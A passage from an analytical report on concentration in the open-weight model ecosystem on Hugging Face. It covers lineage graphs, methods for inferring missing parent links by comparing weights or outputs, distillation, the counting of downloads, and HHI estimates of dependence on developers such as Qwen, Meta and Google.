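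Laufer and colleagues also compared the wording of models' metadata and found that two derivatives of the same parent were more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Random changes should produce the opposite pattern, because two sets of changes would separate the siblings and only one would separate each from the parent. Their explanation is that developers tend to change the same things. For example, base models often list many languages, while their derivatives tend to list one or a few, usually including English. The tags may also exaggerate the effect, since siblings' tags name the same parent and the parent's own tags do not.

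### How concentrated the founders are

The links can also show how many models the rest of the ecosystem builds on. Each parent model's share is the fraction of derivatives made directly from it. Laufer and colleagues don't report an HHI for these shares, but it can be calculated from their counts. Among the 191,072 fine-tuning links, they found 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, out of about 18.25 billion possible pairs. The HHI is the probability that two fine-tunes picked at random have the same parent, which is about 0.0066, so the effective number of parents is about 152.

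That figure covers the whole site, from speech recognition to image generation, and a narrower category can be much more concentrated. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same dataset to study vision-language models, which work with both images and text. The term "founder effect" comes from biology, where a population that starts from a few individuals carries only the genes those individuals happened to have.

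Cebrian found that vision-language models rarely descend from text models in the records. Of 22,928 fine-tuning links from a text-generation parent, only 50 (0.218%) led to a vision-language model. Of 1,063 fine-tuning links to a vision-language model, 1,005 (94.5%) started from another vision-language model. About 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent. Cebrian concludes that image capability enters the ecosystem through a few founder models and then spreads among their descendants.

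The records support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Many vision-language models contain an existing language model joined to a component that processes images, and developers often don't record the language model as a parent. One of the most prolific founders, llava-v1.6-mistral-7b-hf, is named after the Mistral language model inside it. Cebrian acknowledges this reuse, and also that missing entries inflate the number of apparent founders. A founder in this sense is therefore a model with many recorded children, even if it was built from another model.

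Cebrian lists 15 parent models, or checkpoints, with the share of fine-tunes made from each. Donut, a document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver, has the largest share at 28.2%, and the top three together have 48.9%. The 15 shares give an HHI of 0.128 and an effective number of parents of about 7.8.

Grouping the same shares by uploader changes the picture:

| Uploader | Checkpoints listed | Share of fine-tunes |
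|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4 | 29.1% |
| Naver | 1 | 28.2% |
| Google | 5 | 15.5% |
| LLaVA | 1 | 11.3% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 7.2% |
| Unsloth | 1 | 3.5% |
| OpenGVLab | 1 | 2.8% |
| Meta | 1 | 2.3% |

The HHI rises to 0.209 and the effective number falls to about 4.8. Qwen replaces Naver as the leader, although none of its individual models has a tenth of the fine-tunes. Unsloth is an intermediary whose entry is a quantized copy of a Gemma model. Crediting that copy to Google lowers the effective number further, to about 4.6. Crediting the LLaVA model to Mistral would relabel its share without changing the HHI, because Mistral has no other entry on the list.

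These effective numbers describe only the 15 listed parents, not vision-language models as a whole, because the shares add up to 100% and leave nothing for any other parent. The totals also don't match. If the 127 fine-tunes of one Qwen model are 8.59% of the total, the 15 parents have about 1,478 fine-tunes, but elsewhere Cebrian counts only 1,005 links between vision-language models. The two figures apparently come from different selections of data.

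Leaving out small parents can make a large difference. Suppose the 15 parents account for only 70% of the fine-tunes and the rest come from hundreds of parents with one child each. The HHI by checkpoint would be about 0.7² × 0.128, or 0.063, and the effective number would be 16 instead of 7.8. Cebrian also calculated the effective number month by month and found that a few founders dominated early on and the ecosystem then partly diversified. That trend may be more reliable than the level if the omissions are similar from month to month.

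### How the family tree can mislead

Developers often release a model in several sizes, and the records usually treat each size as a separate root. In Laufer and colleagues' data, for example, the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters belong to different families. Llama-3.1-8B is first in Rahman and colleagues' ranking of base models, with 7,544 descendants, but Qwen2.5 has separate entries for five sizes, which total 21,170 descendants. Counting sizes separately is appropriate when the concern is tampering with a particular file, and adding them together is appropriate when the concern is a fault in training data that all sizes share.

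The same ranking lists Meta-Llama-3-8B and Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct as separate base models, although Meta made the second by fine-tuning the first. A missing link like this can split one developer's models into several families. This makes concentration look lower when measured by model, but doesn't affect the figure when models are grouped by developer.

Merges have the opposite effect, because they join families. If someone merges a model from a family of 100 with one from a family of 80, the result is a single family of 181, even though only the new model has ancestors in both. Laufer and colleagues suggest that as merging becomes more common, nearly all the connected models could end up in one family. The size of the largest family would then be a poor measure of any developer's importance. Keeping only the first-listed parent avoids this, but makes the result depend on the order in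 which an uploader listed the parents.

Rahman and colleagues found that their largest connected group contained 61.4% of all nodes. Their graph includes datasets as nodes, so two models with no common ancestor can be in the same group if their developers used the same training data. Including datasets is useful for tracing a contaminated one, but it means the 61.4% isn't comparable with the size of a family of models only.

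Creation dates are unreliable for older models. Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022 and gave every existing model that date. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is therefore dated March 2022. As a result, a chart of the hub's growth starts with an artificial jump, and the recorded time between a parent and its derivative can be zero when it was really years. Cebrian interprets monthly trends only from March 2022 onwards. For later uploads, the dates can help find errors in the recorded parent links. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was older in 99.73% of recorded pairs, so any exception is worth checking.

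Models also disappear. Over three weeks in mid-2025, Rahman and colleagues recorded about 3,843 additions and 779 deletions a day. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models that had been used as sources for other models, and 1,612 of these sources no longer existed. One was Runway's release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was still listed as the parent of 3,038 derivatives. Horwitz and colleagues restored its node by hand. Discarding links to missing models would instead turn those derivatives into separate roots and remove one of the most influential image models from the results.

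Even a complete and accurate tree would show only how many derivatives a model has, not how much they are used. A derivative that nobody downloads adds as much to its parent's count as one with a million users. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, but the most downloaded is a small model that detects explicit images. Horwitz and colleagues added up downloads along the branches and found that half of the models with derivatives had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. Ranking base models by their own downloads would miss that use.

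## Finding parents that the records leave out

In a lineage graph, a derivative with no recorded parent looks like a base model, and its downloads are credited to whoever uploaded it. This happens often because uploaders can leave the parent field empty. The usual estimate, from Horwitz and colleagues, is that over 60% of models have no recorded parent. They write in one place that over 60% of the graph is unknown, but in another that fewer than 30% of models have a recorded parent, which would mean that over 70% have none. Both figures cover every model on the hub, including base models that have no parent to record. The share of derivatives without a recorded parent must be lower, but it is hard to say by how much.

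The share of models with missing parents may also be smaller when weighted by use. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* examined about a million models from January 2025 and found that those without a task tag averaged 168 downloads, compared with 2,168 for the rest. A missing task tag and a missing parent both suggest that the uploader filled in very little, though the two don't always occur together.

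### How missing links change the result

Suppose that 100 derivatives have one download each, and that 50 of them derive from X's base model, 30 from Y's and 20 from Z's. The HHI is 0.38. If some derivatives have no recorded parent, an analyst can leave them out or count each one as a separate base model.

| Missing links | HHI if left out | HHI if counted as base models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 |
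| Half of X's | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Half of Y's and Z's | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Half of everyone's | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Leaving out models with no recorded parent makes the market look less concentrated if those models derive from the leader's, and more concentrated if they derive from its rivals'. If every developer loses the same proportion of its models, the HHI doesn't change. Counting them as base models lowers the HHI in every case because it splits the developers' shares. Which row of the table applies depends on the missing links, so it can't be determined from the records.

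### Names in other files

The easiest way to identify a missing parent is to look for its name elsewhere. Most language models on the hub come with a configuration file, which software needs to load them. This file often has a field giving the name or location of the model the developer started from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* found a candidate parent name for 93% of 317,133 language models by reading this field, and the model card's header when the field didn't help.

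Many of these names mean nothing outside the uploader's computer. One model's starting point, for example, is a temporary folder called `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`. After discarding names that didn't lead to another model in the dataset, the study had 150,951 parent–child pairs. Even if each pair had a different child, more than half of the models would have no identifiable parent.

In the same study, the researchers trained a classifier that uses a model's tags and configuration file settings to predict its licence and how its developer made it, for instance by fine-tuning or merging. This raised the number of chains with a known method from 31,795 to 131,788. But the classifier doesn't predict which model the parent was, so the extra chains follow parent links the researchers already had.

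### Comparing weights

Training a model from scratch starts from random weights, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning and quantizing usually change the weights only slightly. Anyone who can download two models can therefore test whether they share ancestry by comparing their weights, without running either model.

*modelDNA*, a tool from July 2026, does this by sampling. For a model of seven billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It samples positions by a fixed rule, so that models of the same shape can be compared number by number. It then compares four features of the sample with those of known base models and converts the result into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and inconclusive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90.

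The developers tested the tool on 15 hub models from six families, with eight candidate bases. It picked the right parent for all 13 models they scored and reported no matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The method struggled with the two models they left out of the scoring. One had grown from 32 layers to 48, and the tool found no match. The other was a quantized copy in a format the tool couldn't read properly, so it gave no verdict, although it ranked the true parent first.

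*modelDNA* can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, its estimates were off by at most 0.011. An analyst could use such estimates to split a merged model's downloads between its parents. However, the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When the developers left a model's true parent off the list, the tool gave a weight of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents.

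Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units without changing its output. A direct comparison of weights then fails because the same numbers are in different places. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) avoids this by comparing products of weight matrices. Each block of a typical language model transforms its input with one matrix, W_in, and produces a correction with another, W_out. Reordering the units between them does not change the product M = W_out W_in.

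These products have one feature in common even in unrelated models, which is a strong component along the identity matrix I. Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. The lineage score is the cosine between what remains in corresponding blocks, averaged over all blocks. The cosine is 1 for two sets of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

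The score separated related from unrelated models perfectly in tests on 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of small language models. Among public models, two close derivatives of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less. The method requires both models' weights, works only when the models have the same depth and width, and doesn't show which came first.

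*Spanner* does not require matching shapes, because it describes each layer in terms of the tokens (words and word fragments) that the models have in common. Its distance measure runs from 0 for identical weights to about 1.57 (a right angle in radians) for unrelated ones. In a test on 83 documented parent–child pairs, it missed only Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by removing parts of a larger model (pruning) and training the result further.

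The method can also check recorded links. *Spanner* contradicted two of 101 parent labels on the hub. One of the two labels may still be correct, because the model's name describes it as a 0.5-billion-parameter version of its listed one-billion-parameter parent, and pruning can increase the distance between related models. In several other cases, the listed parent was related but another model was closer. Eight training runs listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but were almost identical to Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Such mistakes change shares by model but not by developer, since Alibaba made both models.

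### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. As *modelDNA* recounts, the group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of both models, and the two sets of layer-by-layer measurements had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The repository for the analysis later went offline, and no neutral party could rerun the calculations.

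The 0.927 correlation meant little until people could compare it with values for other pairs of models. It is higher than the roughly 0.3 to 0.7 between unrelated models and similar to the values above 0.9 for known derivatives. But the figures for unrelated models came from the group that made the accusation, and a curve with one point per layer captures little of the information in billions of weights. *modelDNA* uses this measure as only one of its four signals and describes its own positive results as "statistically consistent with derivation", which is about as strong a claim as the correlation supports here.

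Someone measuring concentration can calculate it twice without settling the dispute, crediting Pangu's downloads first to Huawei and then to Alibaba. The HHI by developer may change, but the HHI by country will not, because both companies are Chinese.

### Which model came first

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which of two models is the parent. A link drawn in the wrong direction could credit a base model's downloads to an intermediary. Horwitz and colleagues use upload dates to set the direction, going through a family's models in date order and linking each one to an earlier model with similar weights. They also apply rules based on patterns they had seen on the hub, such as never treating a quantized copy as a parent.

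On three hub families, this method found the right parent for 79%, 80% and 85% of models. Without the rule about quantized copies, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%. Before testing, Horwitz and colleagues kept at most three of each model's derivatives that had no derivatives of their own, and they took the parents of merges from model cards where possible. Parents would probably be harder to find in a complete family with poor documentation.

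In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a third model from the same family to infer, from weights alone, which of two models is the parent. Fine-tuning on different data tends to move the weights in unrelated directions, so a parent and two of its children sit roughly at three corners of a square, with the parent at the corner between the children. The angle between the two children is 90 degrees when measured from the parent (a cosine of 0), while the angle between the parent and one child is 45 degrees when measured from the other child (a cosine of about 0.71). The model with the lower cosine is therefore the likely parent. In real models, the cosines averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

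They tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families, each with one base model. With a single third model for comparison, the method got the direction right in 95.3% of decisions. The signal weakens when a child has changed little. If the child has moved a tenth as far from the parent as the third model has, its expected cosine drops from 0.71 to about 0.10.

The method assumes the analyst already knows which models belong to the family. It is also worse at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each kind of pair) of 82.4%. Its test labels came from the hub's metadata, so the test measures agreement with declared parentage, which may contain errors.

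### Working from outputs

When a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders can't compare its weights with those of other models, but some APIs report the probability the model assigns to a given answer. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds family trees from these probabilities. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to the right answers for that task, and models derived from it partly inherit the increase.

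The method has three steps:

1. Give every model the same questions and answers for each task, and record the average log-probability of the answers.
2. For each possible parent and child, calculate how much the average changes on each task. The score is the largest increase minus either the second-largest increase or the size of the largest decrease, whichever is greater.
3. Choose the tree with the highest total score.

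For example, suppose a model was fine-tuned on translation and its parent on mathematics. Between parent and child, only translation improves, say by 0.8, so the score is 0.8. Between grandparent and child, mathematics also improves, by 0.6, which lowers the score to 0.2. Comparing the child with a cousin that had learned summarization instead would show a decrease on that task, which also lowers the score.

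Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models. When they used the training examples as questions, the method found the right parent for 74% of models. With similar examples that the developers hadn't used in training, it found the right parent for 56%. Naming the root as the parent of every model scored 32%. An outsider is more likely to have only similar examples.

The method also relies on strong assumptions. In the main tests, it was given the root and a complete list of tasks, every step was fine-tuning on a single task, and there were no merges. It also assumes that no generation is missing, which will often be false on a hub where people delete models every day. If a model's parent has been deleted, the method must attach that model to the wrong parent.

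### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer depends on access to the teacher, but the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. In tests by Thakur and Khoury, distilled students had an average lineage score of 0.002 with their teachers, compared with 0.003 for independent models. Comparing weights won't reveal distillation, however good the method becomes.

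Many student models start from an existing model's weights, so they descend from both that model and their teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is named after both its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and the Alibaba model family that supplied its weights, Qwen. Comparing weights would reveal Alibaba's contribution but not DeepSeek's.

Comparing outputs is an alternative, but the results so far are ambiguous. *Spanner* reports the distances between seven students and their teachers under PhyloLM, an earlier method that compares the text models generate. The median was 0.99. Before distillation, the models that became the students had a median distance of 0.80 from the same teachers, so distillation hadn't visibly brought them closer. Unrelated models from the same company were also closer to each other, at 0.78, than students were to their teachers. Seven cases with widely varying results can't rule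 out a better test based on outputs, but similar output is weak evidence of distillation at present.

The remaining evidence is mostly what developers disclose. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* searched for words such as "distilled" and "teacher" and identified 1,892 distilled models among the 150,044 whose method it could determine. The true number is probably higher, even among models with informative names, because the study assigned each model only one method and could label a quantized copy of a distilled model as quantized rather than distilled.

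A lineage graph should therefore show teacher links as a separate kind of arrow and treat the number found as a minimum. These links can matter a lot for dependence. If Y and Z both trained their base models on outputs from X's base model, the HHI by weight ancestry would still be 0.38, even though all three families would depend on X's model.

### From tens of models to millions

Computing cost is no longer the main obstacle to filling in the graph. *Spanner* can compare 1,000 models of eight billion parameters for about $30, not counting downloads. At that rate, processing the roughly 442,000 text-generation models on the hub would cost about $13,000 if they were all that size, plus the cost of the many additional comparisons between them.

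A bigger problem is that the test is too small to show how accurate the tool is. A tool that found the right parent only 80% of the time would still get 13 out of 13 about once in every 18 attempts. A tool that wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs would have a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 107. If it then compared a model with 37 unrelated bases, the number in the *modelDNA* reference database, it would report at least one false match about half the time, assuming the errors were independent. The actual tool may be far more accurate than these examples.

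In a larger evaluation, Li and colleagues tried Nikolić and colleagues' output-based test of relatedness on 2,560 pairs of models. It found 146 of the 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged only one of the 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that error rate, comparing one model with 1,000 unrelated candidates would still produce at least one false match about a third of the time.

Researchers can check their answers only on models with documented parents, so the test models also differ from the models whose parents are missing from the records. Some of the benchmark labels are doubtful too. *Spanner* failed to link one Nvidia model to its labeled parent, Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's own card names a different parent.

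These errors don't necessarily cancel out. A tool with a list of well-known bases can match a derivative only to one of those bases, so its false matches will tend to make the ecosystem look more concentrated. Its missed matches will tend to make the ecosystem look less concentrated if the analyst counts the unmatched models as base models.

Tests on tens of models justify using these tools to estimate how much the missing links could matter, but not adding millions of inferred links to the graph as if they were facts. Inferred links should stay separate from recorded ones, and the estimate should be given as a range.

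Suppose only 40 of the 100 downloads have a known base developer: 20 for X, 12 for Y and 8 for Z. The HHI is lowest if the other 60 belong to many tiny, unrelated bases, which add almost nothing to it:

0.20² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.06

It is highest if all 60 belong to X, the largest developer:

0.80² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.66

The effective number of developers is then anywhere from 1.5 to about 16, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

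An analyst can narrow this range with a random sample instead of tracing every model. The analyst draws several hundred unlabelled models, with probability proportional to downloads, and investigates them using weight comparisons, configuration files and manual checks. Suppose the sample indicates that 30 of the 60 unlabelled downloads belong to X, 9 to Y and 6 to Z, with 15 still unresolved. The totals are then 50 for X, 21 for Y and 14 for Z. The HHI is 0.31 if the unresolved downloads belong to tiny bases and 0.49 if they all belong to X, equivalent to effective numbers of 3.2 and 2.1.

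Sampling error widens this range somewhat. With 400 sampled models, an estimate that half of the unlabelled downloads belong to X has a margin of about five percentage points, or three of the 100 downloads here. The tools' errors could widen the range further, so the analyst should also run the tools on a separate random sample of labelled models and publish how often the results disagree with the records.

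## Weighing open models by use

Nobody can directly observe how often people use an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own computer. Most studies therefore weight models by their downloads from Hugging Face. But Alibaba's Qwen models have 4.6% of downloads in one study and about 46% in another, and China's share ranges from 5% to 56%.

### What counts as a download

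Loading a model requires several files, and Hugging Face counts only the requests for certain ones. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the default is `config.json`, a small settings file. A GET request, which fetches the file, and a HEAD request, which only asks for information about it, each count as one download. A program can therefore add to the total just by checking whether its saved copy is up to date. For models in GGUF, a popular format for running quantized models on home computers, Hugging Face counts every file. Someone who downloads all 12 quantized versions on a page adds 12 downloads, although most people take only one.

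Automated testing inflates the totals further, because many programmers have their code tested after every change, and each test may download a model. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Stored copies lower the totals, because a model can be run many times after one download. A test pipeline that downloads a model 1,000 times a day would add 365,000 downloads in a year, while a hospital that downloads it once and runs it all year would add one.

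Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. That would reduce the pipeline's total to 365 if the records treat it as one user. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which kept 97.6% of all downloads but only 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models. They counted 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) put the hub's unfiltered total at 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, about 20 times as many.

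The other important filter is the one-year window, which excludes downloads of models more than a year old. Longpre and colleagues argue that outdated software accounts for most downloads of old models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* assumes instead that heavily downloaded models are the ones people use. In its data, the old text model BERT accounts for 64% of Google's downloads. Both could be partly right. If a company's search engine downloads BERT whenever a server restarts, those automatic downloads still reflect real use. The window removes them along with downloads made by tests. It also favours developers who release new models often, since each release starts a new one-year window.

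Outside researchers can't apply the per-user filter because Hugging Face's standard figures include repeat downloads by the same user. According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face provides unique counts only as a paid extra, and only for an organization's own models. Users also report, in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that all-time counts dropped from one day to the next, and a reply suggests treating the drops as revisions. Longpre and colleagues used internal records, but they kept only models that were still public when they collected the data, so the downloads of Runway's deleted release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are presumably missing.

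### Three periods

Longpre and colleagues divide the hub's history into three periods. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the 100 largest developers had over 90%. Most downloads were of small models that sort text into categories or turn it into numbers for a search engine to compare.

For 2021, Longpre and colleagues report starting HHIs of around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. These figures are almost certainly swapped. The HHI can't exceed the largest share, so an HHI of 0.6 would require one developer to have at least 60% of downloads, but the top three together had about 60% at most. The HHI by country also can't be lower than the HHI by developer. Switching the figures gives effective numbers of about 3.3 developers and 1.7 countries.

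The second period began with the release of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. Within a year, diffusion models went from less than 1% of downloads to 20%. Thousands of people made adapters for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to over 50%. Companies had about 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

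In the third period, from late 2024, DeepSeek and Qwen gained ground and the concentration indices started to rise again. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the two Chinese developers had 14% of downloads of recent models. China as a whole had 17.1%, compared with 15.8% for the United States.

This renewed concentration started from a low level. The ten largest uploaders that year had 53.4% of downloads, and their squared shares add up to 0.046. No other uploader had more than 2.2%, so the remaining 46.6% adds at most 0.010. The HHI by uploader was therefore between 0.046 and 0.057, the same as for about 18 to 22 uploaders with equal shares. Crediting downloads to base developers instead would probably give a higher figure, because several of the largest uploaders are intermediaries.

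Another trend in the same data makes dependence harder to trace. Up to 2022, 79% of downloads were of models with public training data, but by 2025 only about 39% were. When training data aren't public, outsiders are less likely to find out that two developers trained on the same source.

### The rise of intermediaries

The uploader with the most downloads in the year to August 2025 was lmstudio-community, which publishes converted copies of other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio. It had 16.4% of downloads, and DeepSeek was second with 9.6%. Two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, had 5.4% and 2.6%. Longpre and colleagues put the combined share of the three repackagers at over 22%.

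Demand for quantized copies grew because models got larger. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so most downloads were still of small models while some users moved to very large ones. Many of those users need a quantized copy, and downloading one is easier than making one.

Longpre and colleagues compare the intermediaries to cloud providers, because both turn a developer's product into something customers can use. But intermediaries are easier to replace. A rival to a cloud provider needs data centres, while many people could quantize a model themselves if lmstudio-community closed. An intermediary can therefore have a large share of use without many people depending on it. It still has some influence over which new models are easy to run in their first few days.

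Intermediaries can also obscure which developer's model a derivative originally came from. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that ranks the intermediary Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Many of Unsloth's models are copies of Qwen models. An analyst who credits only the immediate parent will count the models made from those copies as Unsloth's and will underestimate Qwen's importance.

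### Counting only language models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a much narrower set of models. To focus on those behind current language applications, it tracks about 1,500 prominent text-generating models released since ChatGPT and leaves out image generators and the small models used for search and classification.

By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama family (476.0 million). All the tracked models had 2.04 billion, so Qwen's share was about 46%. Lambert and Brand also write that the tracked models had over 3 billion downloads, which would reduce Qwen's share to 31%. The lower total is probably the right one to use, because it matches the sum of their regional figures: 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe.

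The download counts exclude unusual spikes up to July 2025, but from August 2025 they include monthly increases without that filter. China's lead over the United States grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million entirely in the unfiltered period, so some of that growth may be automated traffic.

Counts of derivatives point in the same direction. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives descended from Qwen models, 11% from Meta's and about 10% from Google's:

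HHI = 0.69² + 0.11² + 0.10² = 0.50

The other 10% adds at most 0.01 to the sum of squared shares, so the effective number of base developers was about two, even though Qwen's share was more than six times Meta's.

February was also unusual because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more. With Qwen at 40%, Meta and Google at 10% each, and no other developer above 10%, the effective number would be between 4.5 and 5.6. February's figure of two shows how concentrated use can become after a major release, and an average over more months would probably be higher.

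Lambert and Brand's derivative count excludes models with five or fewer downloads, as well as copies that only convert a model to another format. It also requires the named parent to be on their list, so it would miss a fine-tune of an intermediary's copy of Qwen unless that copy was on the list too.

Small models also dominate download totals, since they are cheaper to run and programmers often use them in tests. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. To compare models more fairly, they introduce the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

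RAM = D / C₁₀

D is the model's downloads a given number of days after release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among leading models of similar size. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, when C₁₀ for its size was about 24,000, so its RAM was about 7. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b had a RAM of 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. By this measure some American models are doing very well, which is hard to see in total downloads. But RAM compares a model with a benchmark and doesn't measure its share of a total, so it can't be used to calculate an HHI.

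### Counting tokens

OpenRouter passes requests from applications to models run by many companies. It records how many tokens each model processes, which is a closer measure of actual use than download counts. Lambert and Brand obtained its monthly figures for the ten most-used open models.

The leaders in January 2026 were different, with DeepSeek at 31.1% of these tokens and the electronics company Xiaomi at 27.2%. Xiaomi had released its model, MiMo-V2-Flash, only the month before, and its success barely showed in the download data. Since the figures cover ten models, at most eight other developers shared the remaining 41.7%. If none of them had a larger share than Xiaomi, the effective number was between 3.8 and 5.2.

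Model size explains much of the contrast with downloads. Qwen had 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which many people can run on their own hardware. DeepSeek had 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion, which few people can run without paying a hosting firm. OpenRouter records only use through hosting firms, so it misses most use of small models.

OpenRouter also misses a lot of hosted use. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because its users and models are a limited selection and its figures favour models that are not available through an API elsewhere. Its data are better evidence that a model has real users than of the model's share of the whole market.

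Lambert and Brand write that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This holds for countries, since Chinese models had 72.7% of the open-model tokens in January 2026 and also led in downloads, but not for individual developers. A government that wants to know how much its companies rely on Chinese models will therefore get a similar answer from usage data or downloads, but a company that wants to know which supplier its competitors use will get different answers.

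### From 4.6% to 46%

The two figures for Qwen's share differ by a factor of ten, and the boundary alone (which kinds of models are counted) could account for a factor of about five. The 4.6% from Longpre and colleagues is a share of downloads of all kinds of models. In the sample of popular models that their annotators examined, text generation had 20.3% of downloads in 2025. If all of Qwen's downloads were of text generators, its share of that category would be 4.6 / 20.3, or about 23%. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different selections of models.

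The period matters too. Longpre and colleagues' data end in August 2025. Qwen had 325.4 million downloads at about that time, barely more than Llama, according to Lambert and Brand. Around two-thirds of Qwen's 942.1 million downloads came in the following six months.

Qwen's share of downloads depends on how a study filters them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct came out in September 2024 and had 175 million downloads by May 2026. Longpre and colleagues would count only downloads from its first year, and each user at most once a day. Lambert and Brand count every request, including those from automated tests. They acknowledge that these tests particularly inflate the totals of small models, where Qwen is strong.

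The remaining difference is who gets credit for a download. In the ranking that gives Qwen 4.6%, Longpre and colleagues credit the uploader, so a download of lmstudio-community's copy of a Qwen model counts for lmstudio-community. Even if lmstudio-community and mlx-community had published only copies of Qwen models, crediting those downloads to Qwen would have raised its share only to 23.6%. The actual increase must be smaller, since they also publish copies of other models. Lambert and Brand count downloads only for the models on their list, so copies by unlisted intermediaries don't reduce Qwen's share.

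Estimates of China's share vary for similar reasons:

| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* | All-time unfiltered downloads, 50 largest entities | 5.2% | 56.4% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Recent models of all kinds, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
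| Lambert and Brand | Language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The 41% comes from Hugging Face's spring report (2026), and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the dates and the American figure. The 41% may be compatible with the 17.1% that Longpre and colleagues found. In their data, 57.6% of downloads were of models from individual users or from international and online groups, which have no assigned country. Without those, China's share is 17.1 / 42.4, or 40%, and the American share is 37%. This suggests that Hugging Face left out models without a country. The periods overlap only partly, so the close match could also be a coincidence.

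Using the public version of the Longpre data, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that Chinese models accounted for over 45% of downloads in 2025. Their figure covers only the most popular recent models, and this restriction again produces a much higher share than the full set does.

China's 5.2% in the unfiltered data is low mainly because programs still constantly download small text, image and audio models from before 2023, and American and European organizations made most of them. Hugging Face is also inaccessible in China, so none of these figures properly measures how much people there use Chinese models.

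### Whether concentration moves in cycles

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the open ecosystem moves in cycles, in which a new technology lets many newcomers in and use then consolidates around the leaders of the next wave. Their data fit this, with concentration high in 2021, lower by 2024 and rising in 2025. But the data cover only one fall and the start of one rise, and showing a cycle would take at least one more of each.

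A changing mix of models can also produce this pattern, even if each category of model has a single supplier throughout. Suppose a hub has only text models, all from one developer, so the HHI is 1. Image models then arrive, all from a second developer, and come to account for half of downloads. The HHI falls to 0.5. If image models grow to 90% of downloads, the HHI rises to 0.82.

Text generation's share of Hugging Face downloads was 21% up to 2022, 11% in 2023 and 20% in 2025. Some of the fall in concentration may therefore reflect the arrival of image generation, and some of the rise may reflect the return of language models.

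Among language models alone, the pattern looks more like a series of dominant developers. In Lambert and Brand's figures, Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023, Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024, and Qwen's was 69% in February 2026. Based on the leader's share alone, the effective number of developers was at most about 3.1, 5.2 and 2.1 at those three points. December 2023 was in the middle of the period when Longpre and colleagues found power spreading out. Derivatives and downloads are different measures, but the spread was probably much weaker among language models than on the hub as a whole.

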